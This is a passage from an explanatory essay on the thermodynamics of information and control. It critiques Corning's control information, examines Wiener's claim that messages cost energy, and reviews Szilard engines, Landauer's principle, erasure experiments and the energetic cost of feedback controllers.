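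Some of Corning's other complaints go too far. He describes a bet on a two-headed coin in which one bettor doesn't know about the trick. Each toss is certain to come up heads, so he says it produces no statistical information, even though money changes hands. But Shannon's measure depends on whose probabilities are used, and for the bettor who thinks the coin is fair, each toss resolves 1 bit of uncertainty. Corning also says that feedback is incomprehensible to an information theorist, although Ashby had used Shannon's measure half a century earlier to set a limit on regulation.

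In place of bits, Corning proposes "control information", the capacity to control how a purposeful system acquires and uses matter and energy. It exists only in use. A red traffic light has some for a driver who stops and none for a driver who doesn't see it. For one unit of information his formula is

I = ln A(u) − ln A(i),

where A(u) is the available energy that the system could control in a given situation and A(i) is the available energy it costs to exercise that control. Available energy means energy that can still do work. Taking the exponential of I gives the ratio A(u)/A(i), which Corning calls the amplification ratio.

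The room thermostat, whose heater uses 200,000 times as much power as its command, is a good test. If the command accounts for all the power used for control, the amplification ratio is 200,000 and I is 12.2. The table below shows the effect of changing one part at a time. It also gives the mutual information between the room and the command, assuming the room is equally likely to be too cold or warm enough.

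| Thermostat | Command | Heater | Control information | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a perfect sensor | 0.01 W | 2,000 W | 12.2 | 1 bit |
| Larger heater | 0.01 W | 4,000 W | 12.9 | 1 bit |
| More sensitive switch | 0.001 W | 2,000 W | 14.5 | 1 bit |
| Sensor that answers at random | 0.01 W | 2,000 W | 12.2 | 0 bits |

Control information therefore changes when the thermostat gets a new heater or switch, even if the command has the same meaning and is just as accurate. Replacing the sensor with one that gives random readings leaves control information unchanged, although the thermostat no longer controls the temperature. Corning could reply that random switching serves no purpose and so doesn't count as control, but someone would have to establish that by checking whether the commands matched the room's temperature, which the formula doesn't measure.

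The formula measures gain, the factor by which an amplifier multiplies power. Engineers already express gain as a logarithm, in decibels, and a ratio of 200,000 is 53 decibels. Gains in decibels add up when amplifiers are connected in series, and Corning's numbers would add up in the same way.

Corning accepts that his quantity has "no fixed structure or value". He compares it to money and points out that one bit might control a single electron or start a nuclear war. His main example is a car and a bicycle. Steering takes about the same mental effort in both, but the driver controls far more energy. If each person uses 100 watts, the ratio is 200 for a car that draws 20,000 watts and below 1 for a cyclist who delivers 75 watts to the pedals. The cyclist therefore has negative control information, despite steering perfectly well. Corning also departs from the formula when he describes the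 car's result as A(u) minus A(i), which is the difference between two energies instead of between their logarithms.

Corning also criticises Bateson's definition of information as differences that make a difference, because matter and energy make differences too. This is a fair objection to the phrase alone, since a harder kick makes a difference to a stone. The objection is weaker once collateral energy is considered, because the dog, unlike the stone, has its own supply of energy to respond with.

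Corning's ratio is still useful to an engineer deciding which control wires to protect, because it shows how much energy depends on a command, and so how much damage a wrong command could do. To find out whether the commands are likely to be right, the engineer would have to compare them with the readings they are supposed to follow, and that comparison is measured in bits.

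## Does sending a message always cost energy?

Wiener argued from electrical noise and from light quanta that no information can pass without some expenditure of energy. On an ordinary telephone line or radio link, noise sets a minimum energy that the receiver must pick up for each bit, but quanta set no such minimum. Neither argument shows that the energy must turn into heat, or even that it must come from the sender.

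### Noise and the received bit

Wiener's formula for a noisy message, ½ log₂((a + b)/b), gives the bits in a single reading. A line that passes a band of frequencies B hertz wide allows 2B independent readings a second. Multiplying the two gives Shannon's formula for the line's capacity, the highest rate at which messages can cross it with as few errors as the users like:

C = B log₂(1 + P/N₀B) bits per second.

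Here P is the power of the received signal and N₀ is the noise power in each hertz of bandwidth. The energy received per bit is P/C. If x stands for the ratio of signal to noise, P/N₀B, then

P/C = N₀ ln 2 × x/ln(1 + x).

The fraction x/ln(1 + x) is greater than 1 and approaches 1 as x shrinks. Widening the band at a fixed power makes x shrink, because a wider band lets in more noise. Each reading then carries less information, but the number of readings grows faster than the information in each one falls. The energy per bit therefore falls towards a lower limit of N₀ ln 2.

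Thermal noise comes from the random motion of particles in anything warm. For this noise, N₀ = kT, so the minimum energy per bit is kT ln 2. The table shows how the energy per bit of a 4.14 × 10⁻¹⁵ watt signal approaches this minimum at 300 K.

| Bandwidth | Capacity (bits per second) | Energy per bit (10⁻²¹ joules) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kHz | 346,000 | 11.97 |
| 1 MHz | 1,000,000 | 4.14 |
| 10 MHz | 1,375,000 | 3.01 |
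| 100 MHz | 1,436,000 | 2.88 |
| Unlimited | 1,443,000 | 2.87 |

These figures are for the energy that reaches the receiving aerial. If only a billionth of a transmitter's power reaches it, the transmitter has to send out a billion times as much.

They also assume long messages. *Joint source-channel coding with feedback* (2015) explains that Shannon's minimum applies in the limit of a growing number of bits. A single bit sent with that energy, as a positive or negative pulse, is received wrongly about one time in eight. Coding avoids such errors by spreading the bits of a long message over many pulses. With feedback, even a single bit can be sent reliably with the minimum energy, according to *Communicating One Bit over a Delay Constrained Gaussian MIMO Channel with Feedback* (2016), if the receiver can report back over a noise-free channel. That result doesn't count the energy used by the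 return channel, though, and by Shannon's formula a noise-free channel has no minimum energy anyway.

The minimum energy per bit on this kind of link, kT ln 2, is not fixed, because it depends on temperature. Cooling the whole link from 300 K to 3 K would cut it a hundredfold. Temperature is the only variable in it. Wiener presented noise as a consequence of quantum theory and of the fact that electric current consists of separate electrons. Separate electrons do cause one kind of noise, but kT ln 2 contains neither the electron's charge nor Planck's constant, which sets the size of quanta.

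### Light quanta

A quantum of radiation at frequency ν has energy hν, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. At 1 MHz, a radio frequency, that is 6.6 × 10⁻²⁸ joules, or about one six-millionth of kT at room temperature. A radio receiver working at the noise limit would pick up more than four million of these quanta for every bit, so quanta do not set the limit on radio. At room temperature, hν equals kT at about 6 million MHz, in the far infrared. A quantum of green light has an energy of nearly 100 kT.

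So each frequency has a smallest quantum of energy, but this doesn't set a minimum energy per bit. The sender can always choose a lower frequency. The sender can also put many bits on one quantum. Suppose the sender and receiver divide a second into 1,024 slots, and the sender emits a one-quantum flash in one of them. The receiver learns 10 bits from which slot the flash arrives in, at a tenth of a quantum per bit. With a million slots, the same flash would carry about 20 bits.

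Ding, Pavlichin and Wilde (2017), in *Quantum Channel Capacities Per Unit Cost*, use timing codes of this kind to get the most information out of each photon (a quantum of light). They describe the infinite values that some calculations give as a long-standing problem, and propose avoiding them by limiting the length of the code. A formula in Jarzyna (2017), *Classical capacity per unit cost for quantum channels*, shows where the infinities come from. If one signal uses no energy, as with darkness, the information per unit of energy depends on how well the receiver can tell it from the signal that does use energy. A flash is unmistakable against perfect darkness, so the information per unit of energy has no upper limit.

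Warm surroundings give off stray photons that the receiver can mistake for the signal. For a light pulse against thermal radiation, Jarzyna's formula again gives a minimum received energy of kT ln 2 per bit, whatever the frequency. At room temperature, a green photon could then carry about 140 bits, but it would need around 10⁴² time slots. Even if each slot lasted only 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, the receiver would have to wait more than two billion times the age of the universe. Sending bits faster requires shorter pulses and therefore higher frequencies, so on a noiseless electromagnetic line the minimum energy per bit rises in proportion to the bit rate.

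### Energy carried, dissipated and supplied

Wiener's "expenditure of energy" could mean the energy the signal carries, the energy the link dissipates as heat, or the energy the receiver supplies to respond. These amounts can differ by large factors.

Suppose a wire signals "on" when charged to 1 volt. If it stores charge like a capacitor of one picofarad (10⁻¹² farads), it holds half a picojoule at that voltage. Connecting it abruptly to a 1-volt supply dissipates another half picojoule in its resistance. But if the supply raises the voltage steadily over a period a hundred times the wire's response time, the loss falls to about a hundredth of a picojoule. Lowering the voltage just as slowly returns most of the stored energy to the supply. The "on" signal carries half a picojoule whether the wire is charged abruptly or slowly, and the heater at the far end takes its 2,000 watts from the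 mains.

The P in Shannon's formula is the power the signal carries. Tasnim, Freitas and Wolpert (2023), in *Entropy production in communication channels*, point out that the medium need not dissipate this power, so the formula doesn't give the thermodynamic entropy a transmission produces. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, attributes the confusion between using energy and dissipating it partly to casual talk at blackboards. In the 1950s it seemed natural that an elementary logic step should involve an energy of about kT, to protect it from noise, and people came to treat the energy "associated with" a step as energy the step had to dissipate. It became clear only in 1961 that the unavoidable dissipation comes from discarding information.

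### Landauer's slow channel

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, concluded that a message can in principle travel with as little energy dissipation as one likes. One of his arguments was that people can communicate by shipping a memory device. If there is no minimum energy loss in keeping a bit in storage, there shouldn't be one in carrying it to someone else. Getting a memory card moving takes energy, but a good enough brake could recover it at the other end.

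Critics might ask how the bit gets into and out of the memory, so in 1987 he described a link in more detail. The link is a row of wells, each with one particle that can move left or right against friction. Machinery can slowly change a well from one valley to two valleys with a ridge between them, and back again. A particle in the left valley means 0, and one in the right valley means 1.

Suppose well A holds a 1, and a spring connects its particle to the particle in the next well, B, which still has a single valley. The spring pulls B's particle slightly to the right. As a ridge slowly rises in B, the particle settles in the right-hand valley, so B also holds a 1. The machinery then lowers the ridge in A while the spring keeps A's particle on the right, leaving A ready for another bit.

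Landauer assumed that the friction is proportional to speed, so a particle that covers the same distance at half the speed dissipates half as much heat, and the machinery can always go slower. There also has to be an empty well between one bit and the next. If the well on the other side of A already holds a 0 when A's ridge comes down, the two springs cancel out, and A's particle may jump across the ridge at random, which dissipates kT ln 2. Each bit moves slowly along the row, but the data rate need not be low, because in principle the wells can be packed as closely as the designer likes.

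In 1996 Landauer added a quantum version that works like a ski lift. Wells pick up bits at one end, carry them to the other, and return in a standard state. The machinery unloads a bit by swapping the states of two wells, without erasing either. Errors do have to be erased, but the heat this produces is proportional to the error rate, which can be small.

He didn't propose either device as practical technology. Both need machinery along the whole length of the link that can recover nearly all the energy it supplies to the wells. His argument convincingly shows that no law of physics sets a minimum dissipation for every message, but it doesn't determine how much a link dissipates at a given speed. In *A universal tradeoff between power, precision and speed in physical communication*, Lahiri, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2016) note that information theory and thermodynamics give no general limit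 relating these three quantities, and try to find one.

### The cost of sudden switching

But in most real channels, like a logic gate, the input changes abruptly and the output then settles. Tasnim and colleagues studied such channels using stochastic thermodynamics, the theory of heat and entropy in small, fluctuating systems far from equilibrium.

In the simplest version of their model, the receiver has two states, and the one that matches the sender's symbol is lower in energy by an amount ε. Random thermal motion sometimes knocks the receiver into the wrong state, so it matches with probability

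p = 1/(1 + e^(−ε/kT)).

When the sender switches symbols, the low-energy state becomes the high-energy one. The receiver then drops into the new low-energy state, giving off an average of (2p − 1)ε of heat. If 0s and 1s are equally likely and follow no pattern, the sender switches half the time, which gives the energy figures below.

| Receiver is right | Energy difference ε | Information per symbol | Heat per bit received |
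|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 2.2 kT | 0.53 bits | 2.4 × kT ln 2 |
| 99% of the time | 4.6 kT | 0.92 bits | 3.5 × kT ln 2 |
| 99.9% of the time | 6.9 kT | 0.99 bits | 5.0 × kT ln 2 |

Waiting longer between symbols doesn't reduce these energy losses, because the model already gives the receiver time to settle. The heat comes from switching abruptly. If the sender shifted the energies gradually, the receiver could adjust along the way and the heat per switch would fall towards zero, as it does in Landauer's wells. The model is consistent with Landauer's result because it drops one of his conditions, that changes are gradual, and calculates the heat released without it.

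Tasnim and colleagues also found that sending more information doesn't always produce more heat. If the receiver is in contact with two bodies at different temperatures, heat leaks through it from the hotter to the colder even when nobody sends a message. Bringing the temperatures together can both stop the leak and let more information through. At high capacities, however, each extra bit takes more energy than the one before, so splitting a stream of data over several channels can save energy.

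Freitas, Harunari and Esposito (2026) give a more general result in *Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels*. They accept Landauer's point that there is no universal minimum, but prove a minimum for a broad class of channels in which the sender switches symbols suddenly and holds each one long enough for the receiver to settle into a steady pattern of behaviour. On average, each use of such a channel produces at least k ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy for every bit of mutual information between sender and receiver. At a single temperature T, that means at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit.

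The proof first shows that when the symbol changes, the receiver has to relax from its old pattern to a new one, and the more the two patterns differ, the more entropy this must produce. The receiver's pattern carries information about which symbol was sent only if different symbols lead to different patterns. The proof then shows that the difference between the patterns, averaged over all pairs of successive symbols, is at least as large as the mutual information.

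No useful channel reaches this minimum, but very noisy ones that dissipate nothing at rest come within a factor of about two of it. Because the energy is dissipated in switching between symbols, the most efficient way to send information may be to repeat symbols more often. For an almost error-free channel with two symbols, Freitas and colleagues calculate that once a switch produces more than about 6.2 times as much entropy as a repeat, using one symbol more often than the other gives the most information per unit of entropy.

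They also found that sending slowly, as Landauer proposed, can waste more energy per bit. Some channels dissipate energy even while the symbol stays the same, as an amplifier does when it draws current all the time, so holding each symbol for longer uses more energy.

Yadav and Wolpert (2024) seem to go further in *Minimal thermodynamic cost of communication*, which derives a minimum amount of heat that every channel must release. The Santa Fe Institute's *For computational devices, talk isn't cheap* describes this heat as unavoidable when information passes through a system. Freitas and colleagues object that the minimum comes from resetting the sender's input for the next symbol, which is erasure rather than transmission. If they are right, the minimum does not apply to a link that returns its used symbols without erasing them, as Landauer's ski lift does.

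### A message without energy from the sender

All the channels described so far pass some energy from the sender to the receiver, even if someone recovers it later. Jonsson, Martín-Martínez and Kempf calculated in *Information transmission without energy exchange* (2014) that a quantum field can carry a message without passing energy from the sender to the receiver.

The sender, Alice, and the receiver, Bob, each have a detector with two energy levels that they can connect to a massless field (one whose waves travel at the speed of light). In flat space with three dimensions, a disturbance in such a field passes at exactly that speed and leaves nothing behind, but with one or two dimensions of space it leaves a trace. Alice briefly connects her detector to the field to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0. Bob waits until any light from Alice has gone past, then connects his detector for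 a while and checks whether it is in its upper level.

Alice's action slightly changes the odds of that. Suppose the chance is 30 per cent when she does nothing and 32 per cent when she connects. If she sends a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, Bob will guess it correctly 51 per cent of the time. Each attempt carries only about 0.0003 bits, but with enough repetition and coding Alice can send a reliable message.

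Connecting a detector to a field and disconnecting it takes work, or sometimes releases energy. The trace Alice leaves changes how much work Bob has to do on average, and this work accounts for the change in his detector's energy. Jonsson and colleagues call the scheme "Quantum Collect Calling", after phone calls charged to the receiver, because Bob supplies the energy. They also argue that Alice can't be supplying it. In one dimension of space, any number of Bobs could pick up the same trace while too far apart to affect each other, and Alice couldn't supply energy to them all.

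Switching Alice's detector can still put energy into the field. But Jonsson (2015), in *Information travels in massless fields in 1+1 dimensions where energy cannot*, showed that with one dimension of space this energy travels only at the speed of light, while the trace in the field stays behind. Any energy from Alice has therefore passed Bob before he switches on his detector. The paper also found the effect inside a cavity and with a different kind of detector, so it isn't specific to the original model.

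The scheme doesn't work between detectors at rest in flat three-dimensional space. Curved space allows it in principle, though the trace fades with distance. Jonsson and colleagues suggest that superconducting circuits and graphene could imitate fields with fewer dimensions. Their result is theoretical, but it directly answers Wiener's argument because no quantum has to travel from Alice to Bob.

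Later papers considered the total energy that communication requires. Barcellos and Landulfo (2021), in *Relativistic Quantum Communication*, studied a sender and a receiver who each have a qubit, a two-level quantum system, and communicate through a field. They found that if the qubits already exist for some other purpose, using them to communicate takes no extra energy. *Landauer principle and the second law in a relativistic communication scenario* (2024) also counts the work of switching the interactions on and off, and reaches a similar conclusion that sending the message requires no energy in addition to that work.

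### What is left of Wiener's claim

Wiener was right that a message needs a physical carrier, and that carrier must be able to affect the receiver. *Thermodynamic criteria for signaling in quantum channels* (2025) shows that a quantum channel can signal only to the extent that it preserves departures from thermal equilibrium. If every input came out in the same equilibrium state, the receiver would learn nothing. Maxwell's demon had this problem when the light around it was at the same temperature as its gas. But a departure from equilibrium does not correspond to a fixed amount of energy. In Landauer's wells, the left and right valleys are equally deep, so a 0 and a 1 have the same energy.

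Wiener's claim fails if it is read as setting a universal minimum energy per bit, and the sender doesn't always have to pass energy to the receiver. But a link that has to work at a certain speed and reliability will generally use some energy, and how much depends on how the link works. The physicists Bryant and Machta, whom Freitas and colleagues quote, say that figures for this energy use "can only be obtained by making reference to the physics of the system".

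This also weakens Wiener's remark that there is "no sharp boundary" between energetic and informational coupling. Alice affects Bob through a message but gives him no energy, so their coupling is informational but not energetic. On a telephone line the coupling is both, as Wiener said, and collect calling is too exotic to affect the design of ordinary controllers such as thermostats.

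## What does a controller pay for information, and what can it gain?

Sending a message takes no fixed amount of energy. Using one to control something is a separate question, which physicists have studied mainly through Maxwell's demon. *Thermodynamics of adiabatic feedback control* (Allahverdyan and Saakian, 2008) describes the demon as a control device meant to reduce entropy. Like a thermostat, it has a sensor, a rule and an actuator (the gate). But it has only the random motion of molecules at a single temperature to work with, whereas a thermostat directs power from the mains.

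### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon's job to one molecule and one yes-or-no question. Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, describe his cycle. A gas molecule moves around in a box whose walls stay at temperature T, and a controller takes four steps:

1. It slides a thin partition into the middle of the box, trapping the molecule in one half.
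2. It measures which half the molecule is in. Both are equally likely, so the reading gives 1 bit.
3. It ties a weight to the partition so that the weight rises as the partition moves towards the empty half. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and gradually pushes it to the end of the box.
4. It unties the weight and takes out the partition, ready to start again.

One molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v. As its space grows from half the box to the whole box, V, it does work

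W = ∫ (kT/v) dv from V/2 to V = kT ln 2,

which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. The molecule loses a little speed each time it pushes the partition and regains it from the warm walls, so the energy comes from the heat of the surroundings. The measurement tells the controller how to tie the weight. If the controller gets this wrong, the weight falls instead of rising.

Szilard's engine seems to turn heat from surroundings at one temperature into work without changing anything else. That would break the second law, so the full cycle must also use at least as much work as it produces.

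### Measurement or memory?

Szilard concluded that a simple measuring device "generates exactly that quantity of entropy which is required by thermodynamics" (quoted in Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield, 2016, *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*). The physicist Léon Brillouin also attributed this entropy to measurement in 1951, and so in effect did Wiener, whose demon needed outside light to see.

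*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) recounts how the answer changed. In 1961 Landauer was looking for the least power a computer needs. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possibility and no entropy. Since total entropy can't fall, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, so they must receive at least kT ln 2 of heat. This is Landauer's principle, and it applies to a reset that works the same way whatever the memory holds. If a machine has a record that the memory holds 1, it can in principle change the 1 to 0 without releasing this heat.

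In 1982 the physicist Charles Bennett applied the principle to the demon. He showed that a measurement need not take any work, because it only copies the molecule's position into a blank memory. (Copying between wells in Landauer's slow channel is such a step.) But the memory is then no longer blank, so the demon has to erase it before using it again.

The table follows one ideal cycle, with entropy in bits. The last column gives the change in the surroundings since the start.

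| Stage | Molecule | Memory | Both together | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition in place | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the measurement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the expansion | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| After erasing the memory | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

After the measurement, the molecule and the memory have only 1 bit of entropy between them, because the memory always matches the molecule's position. During the expansion, the molecule can move to either side, so the two no longer always match. The surroundings supply kT ln 2 of heat, which becomes work. Erasing the memory returns the same amount of heat to the surroundings. The last two columns always add up to 1 bit, so total entropy never falls.

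A demon with plenty of blank memory could delay using energy to erase it. With a terabyte, it could extract about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules before the memory was full, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand about 2 millimetres.

The disagreement between Szilard and Bennett is partly about how to account for the energy a demon uses. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, point out that resetting an unknown memory to 0 is the same operation as writing a 0 into it. A demon that writes each new reading over the last one has no separate erasing step, so it must expend energy when it measures, as Szilard thought. Bennett's demon starts with a blank memory and expends the energy later, when it erases that memory.

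### What an imperfect sensor can earn

Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda, two Japanese physicists, extended the second law to controllers whose sensors make mistakes. Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, state their result, which limits the average work W that a controller can extract:

W ≤ −ΔF + kT × I.

Here F is the system's free energy, the part of its energy that can do work at a fixed temperature, and −ΔF is the amount by which it decreases. I is the mutual information between the system and the measurement, expressed in nats, which use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is 0.693 nats. Without a measurement, I is zero and the formula becomes the ordinary second law. In Szilard's engine the box ends each cycle as it began, so ΔF is zero, and a perfect sensor allows at most kT ln 2 of work per cycle.

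If the sensor reports the wrong half 10 per cent of the time, its mutual information is 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats, the same as for the thermostat sensor with that error rate. The controller can therefore gain at most 0.37 kT per cycle on average, about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

To get that much, the controller has to allow for the errors. If it always drove the partition to the end of the box, one cycle in ten would squeeze the molecule into almost no space, which takes an enormous amount of work. Suppose instead that it stops the partition when the side indicated by the sensor fills a fraction f of the box. A correct reading then yields kT ln(2f) of work, and a wrong one yields kT ln(2(1 − f)), which is a loss. The table shows the average at 300 K.

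| Partition stops at | Correct reading | Wrong reading | Average | Average in joules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.41 kT | −0.69 kT | 0.30 kT | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 90% | 0.59 kT | −1.61 kT | 0.37 kT | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 99% | 0.68 kT | −3.91 kT | 0.22 kT | 0.9 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 99.9% | 0.69 kT | −6.21 kT | 0.001 kT | 0.006 × 10⁻²¹ |

Stopping at 90 per cent, which matches the sensor's reliability, is best and reaches the Sagawa–Ueda limit exactly. A controller that treats the same sensor as 99.9 per cent reliable gains almost nothing.

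### Information engines in the laboratory

Toyabe and colleagues built what they call the first Szilard-type demon. They pinned a pair of joined plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface in liquid, leaving the pair free to rotate. Electric fields made some angles easier to reach than others, like the steps of a spiral staircase. Collisions with surrounding molecules occasionally turned the pair one step up, but more often one step down.

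A camera checked the angle every 44 milliseconds. If the pair had happened to climb into a chosen region, a computer changed the field 1.1 milliseconds later so that the pair would tend to keep climbing instead of slipping back. The pair was in that region at 5.9 per cent of the checks, so each check gave 0.22 nats on average. In each cycle, the pair gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the work the field did on it, which is 28 per cent of the Sagawa–Ueda limit. When the delay was long enough, the pair went down the staircase instead, because the camera's readings, though as accurate as before, were out of date by the time the field changed.

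Toyabe and colleagues acknowledge that the computer used more energy than the beads gained. If the camera and computer together drew 100 watts, they would use 4.4 joules per cycle, more than 10²² times the beads' gain.

Koski and colleagues came closer to Szilard's design by using an electron in place of the molecule. They cooled two tiny metal islands to about 0.1 K, where an extra electron was equally likely to be on either. A detector found which island held the electron, and a quick change of voltage trapped it there. As the voltage slowly returned to its starting value, heat from the islands helped the electron hop to the island where its energy was higher. This heat reduced the work needed to bring the voltage back.

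Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 per cycle. In cycles where the voltage trapped the electron on the correct island, the average was about 0.9 kT ln 2. Without measurement, half the cycles would have gone wrong, and Koski and colleagues calculate that the engine would have used up 1.55 kT ln 2 per cycle instead of producing work. At 0.1 K, kT ln 2 is about 10⁻²⁴ joules.

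More recent engines use many particles. The engine in *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025) compresses microscopic particles suspended in a liquid. It checks whether a region near the wall is empty, and if so, the piston moves in without pushing any particles. If the region is empty with probability p, each successful move stores kT ln(1/p) of free energy, so the average gain per check is p × kT ln(1/p). This is greatest when p is 1/e, or about 37 per cent, and the experiment found the same optimum at different particle densities.

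At that optimum, a check gives 0.66 nats of information but yields only 0.37 kT of work, or 56 per cent of the Sagawa–Ueda limit, even if the piston works perfectly. The rest of the information goes unused because the controller does nothing when it finds a particle in the region. *Piston-Like Information Engine II* (2026) replaces the suspended particles with bristle bots, small vibrating robots that propel themselves. The best distance for the piston to move then switches between two regimes as the robots become more crowded. The robots have their own power and are not in thermal equilibrium, so kT no longer determines how much work a measurement can yield.

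*Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (Wei, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficiency of 59.1 per cent for an engine made from a single calcium ion. This figure is the work divided by the energy put in, whereas Toyabe and colleagues' 28 per cent is the work divided by the value of the information, so the two are not comparable. Measuring a quantum system can change its energy, and in this engine the measurement mainly replaced a heat source. The energy input also includes the energy needed to reset the memory, which Wei and colleagues calculated without physically resetting it.

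Their controller also did not respond to live readings. Reading the ion's state heated it, so they collected the measurement statistics first. They then cooled the ion again, prepared it in the state each result would have left it in, and applied the matching response.

A simulation suggests that a better control rule could extract more work. *A neural-network Maxwell's demon learns cold damping for work extraction* (Whitelam, Ciliberto and Bellon, 2026) models a tiny vibrating beam held by a movable spring. A simple rule based on the beam's position extracted about 0.5 kT of work per relaxation time, the roughly 1.4 milliseconds the beam takes to exchange energy with its surroundings. A neural network trained on position data extracted about 50 per cent more. Another network, which received the beam's velocity, reached 0.98 kT, just below the limit of 1 kT set by how fast heat can flow into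 the beam.

The second network's rule was nearly linear. It moved the spring against the beam's motion in proportion to the beam's speed, a method physicists already used to cool small oscillators. An exactly linear rule did essentially as well. The output is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts, so supplying the hundredth of a watt for the thermostat's command would take more than 3,000 trillion beams. This calculation leaves out the energy needed to run the controller. *Harnessing higher-dimensional fluctuations in an information engine* (2025) likewise reports its engine's performance without counting the energy used for almost continuous measurement.

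### Testing the cost of erasure

Bérut and colleagues published the first direct test of Landauer's principle in 2012. They used a glass bead 2 micrometres across, suspended in water, as a one-bit memory. A laser switched between two points 10,000 times a second, which in effect gave the bead two wells to sit in. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1.

To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT. They then moved the water cell so that the water's drag pushed the bead towards the left well, and raised the barrier again. This was meant to leave the bead on the left wherever it had started. They calculated the heat from the bead's path and the force of the water, because kT ln 2 is far too small to measure with a thermometer.

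Slower pushes gave off less heat. On the fitted curve, a 5-second push gives off about 2.3 kT and a 30-second push about 1.0 kT. Extrapolating the data to an infinitely slow push gives 0.72 kT, close to the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, stresses that kT ln 2 assumes a very slow process, whereas real erasure takes a limited time and the heat varies from one attempt to the next.

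The bead didn't always reach the correct well, and incomplete erasure has a lower minimum. If it succeeds with probability p, the minimum is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

For an 80 per cent success rate this is 0.19 kT, and Bérut and colleagues measured 0.26 kT. For 90 per cent it is 0.37 kT, the same amount of energy that Szilard's engine can extract with a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time. To estimate the energy needed for complete erasure, they averaged only the attempts in which the bead ended in the correct well. This is an approximation, so their figure of 0.72 kT is less direct than it looks.

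Jun and colleagues avoided this problem by using a barrier of 13 kT. They tracked a 200-nanometre particle with a camera and used electric forces, updated every 10 milliseconds, to imitate two wells. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work in the slow limit. They also ran a control experiment with almost the same changes to the wells but no push towards either side. The particle could then end up in either well, so nothing was erased, and the work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. This comparison is the best evidence that the work is needed to reduce two possibilities to one, not to move the barrier.

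### Norton's objection

The philosopher of physics John Norton remains unconvinced by such arguments. He objects that proofs of Landauer's principle are either circular or ignore fluctuations.

Landauer's argument above shows the circularity. It assumes the second law, that total entropy can't fall, and concludes that erasing a memory must release heat. But the demon is meant to challenge the second law, so we can't use this conclusion to prove that the demon obeys it.

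Norton argues that fluctuations disrupt the ideal steps in Bennett's cycle. A step that dissipates no energy has to stay almost perfectly balanced, but at the scale of a molecule, random motion keeps upsetting the balance. A partition light enough for one molecule to push would itself jump back and forth. Making each step finish reliably takes a stronger push, which dissipates energy, and the measurement and expansion might then dissipate as much energy as erasure or more.

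*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) argues that the principle follows rigorously from statistical physics. One such argument starts from mechanics instead of the second law. The laws of motion never turn two different exact arrangements of particles into the same one, so if a memory goes from two possible states to one, the difference between them must remain in its surroundings. This largely answers the charge of circularity, but calculating the amount of heat from that difference still requires assuming that the surroundings are in thermal equilibrium.

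The experiments address only part of the point about fluctuations. In Jun and colleagues' data, some erasures took less work than kT ln 2, and a few took a negative amount, but the average approached the predicted minimum, so the principle holds on average despite the particle's fluctuations. But their method deliberately leaves out the energy used by the camera, computer and lighting. Norton could accept their figure of 0.71 kT and still doubt that a complete device, including whatever moves the wells, could run on so little energy. Jun and colleagues say their tests answer the demon's threat to the second law, but a measurement on one part of the apparatus can't establish that.

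### A controller made of matter

The cost of the rest of the apparatus is easier to study if the controller is part of the physical model. Ehrich, Still and Sivak (2022), in *Energetic cost of feedback control*, treat it as a second body that interacts with the first. In their example, a particle jitters about in a trap, rather like a marble in a bowl, and the controller is the bowl. No outside observer measures the particle. The experimenter only changes the forces between the two bodies on a fixed timetable, and each cycle has two parts:

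- The bowl becomes free to move, and the forces centre it on the particle with a certain error. This happens so quickly that the particle stays where it is.
- The bowl becomes almost immovable, and the particle wanders up its sides, taking in heat.

When the bowl centres itself again, the particle is back near the bottom and has less energy. The difference is the work that the engine extracts. But the bowl's position now depends closely on the particle's, and bringing that about takes work of at least

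kT × [H(old position) − H(new position)],

where each H is the uncertainty, in nats, about the bowl's position for someone who knows where the particle is. The work needed to run the controller is therefore at least kT times the reduction in entropy that it achieves.

The table applies their formulas to a bowl that moves every 0.3 relaxation times. The error is the variance of the bowl's position around the particle, as a percentage of the particle's natural variance in the trap.

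| Error | Work extracted per cycle | Minimum work to run the controller | Extracted as a share of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 50% | 0.11 kT | 0.19 kT | 61% |
| 10% | 0.20 kT | 0.81 kT | 25% |
| 1% | 0.22 kT | 1.91 kT | 12% |

The controller always uses more energy than it extracts, unless it does nothing. Greater precision soon stops being worthwhile. Cutting the error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lets the controller extract a tenth more work but more than doubles the energy it uses. Part of the loss occurs because the trap keeps the same shape while the particle moves. Ehrich and colleagues say that a trap that changed shape during this time could extract more work.

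Their result also clarifies the dispute over measurement and erasure. The bowl has no separate memory to erase, and each new position replaces the old one. The minimum energy required depends on how much the update has to change, so less is needed if the old position already predicts where the particle will be.

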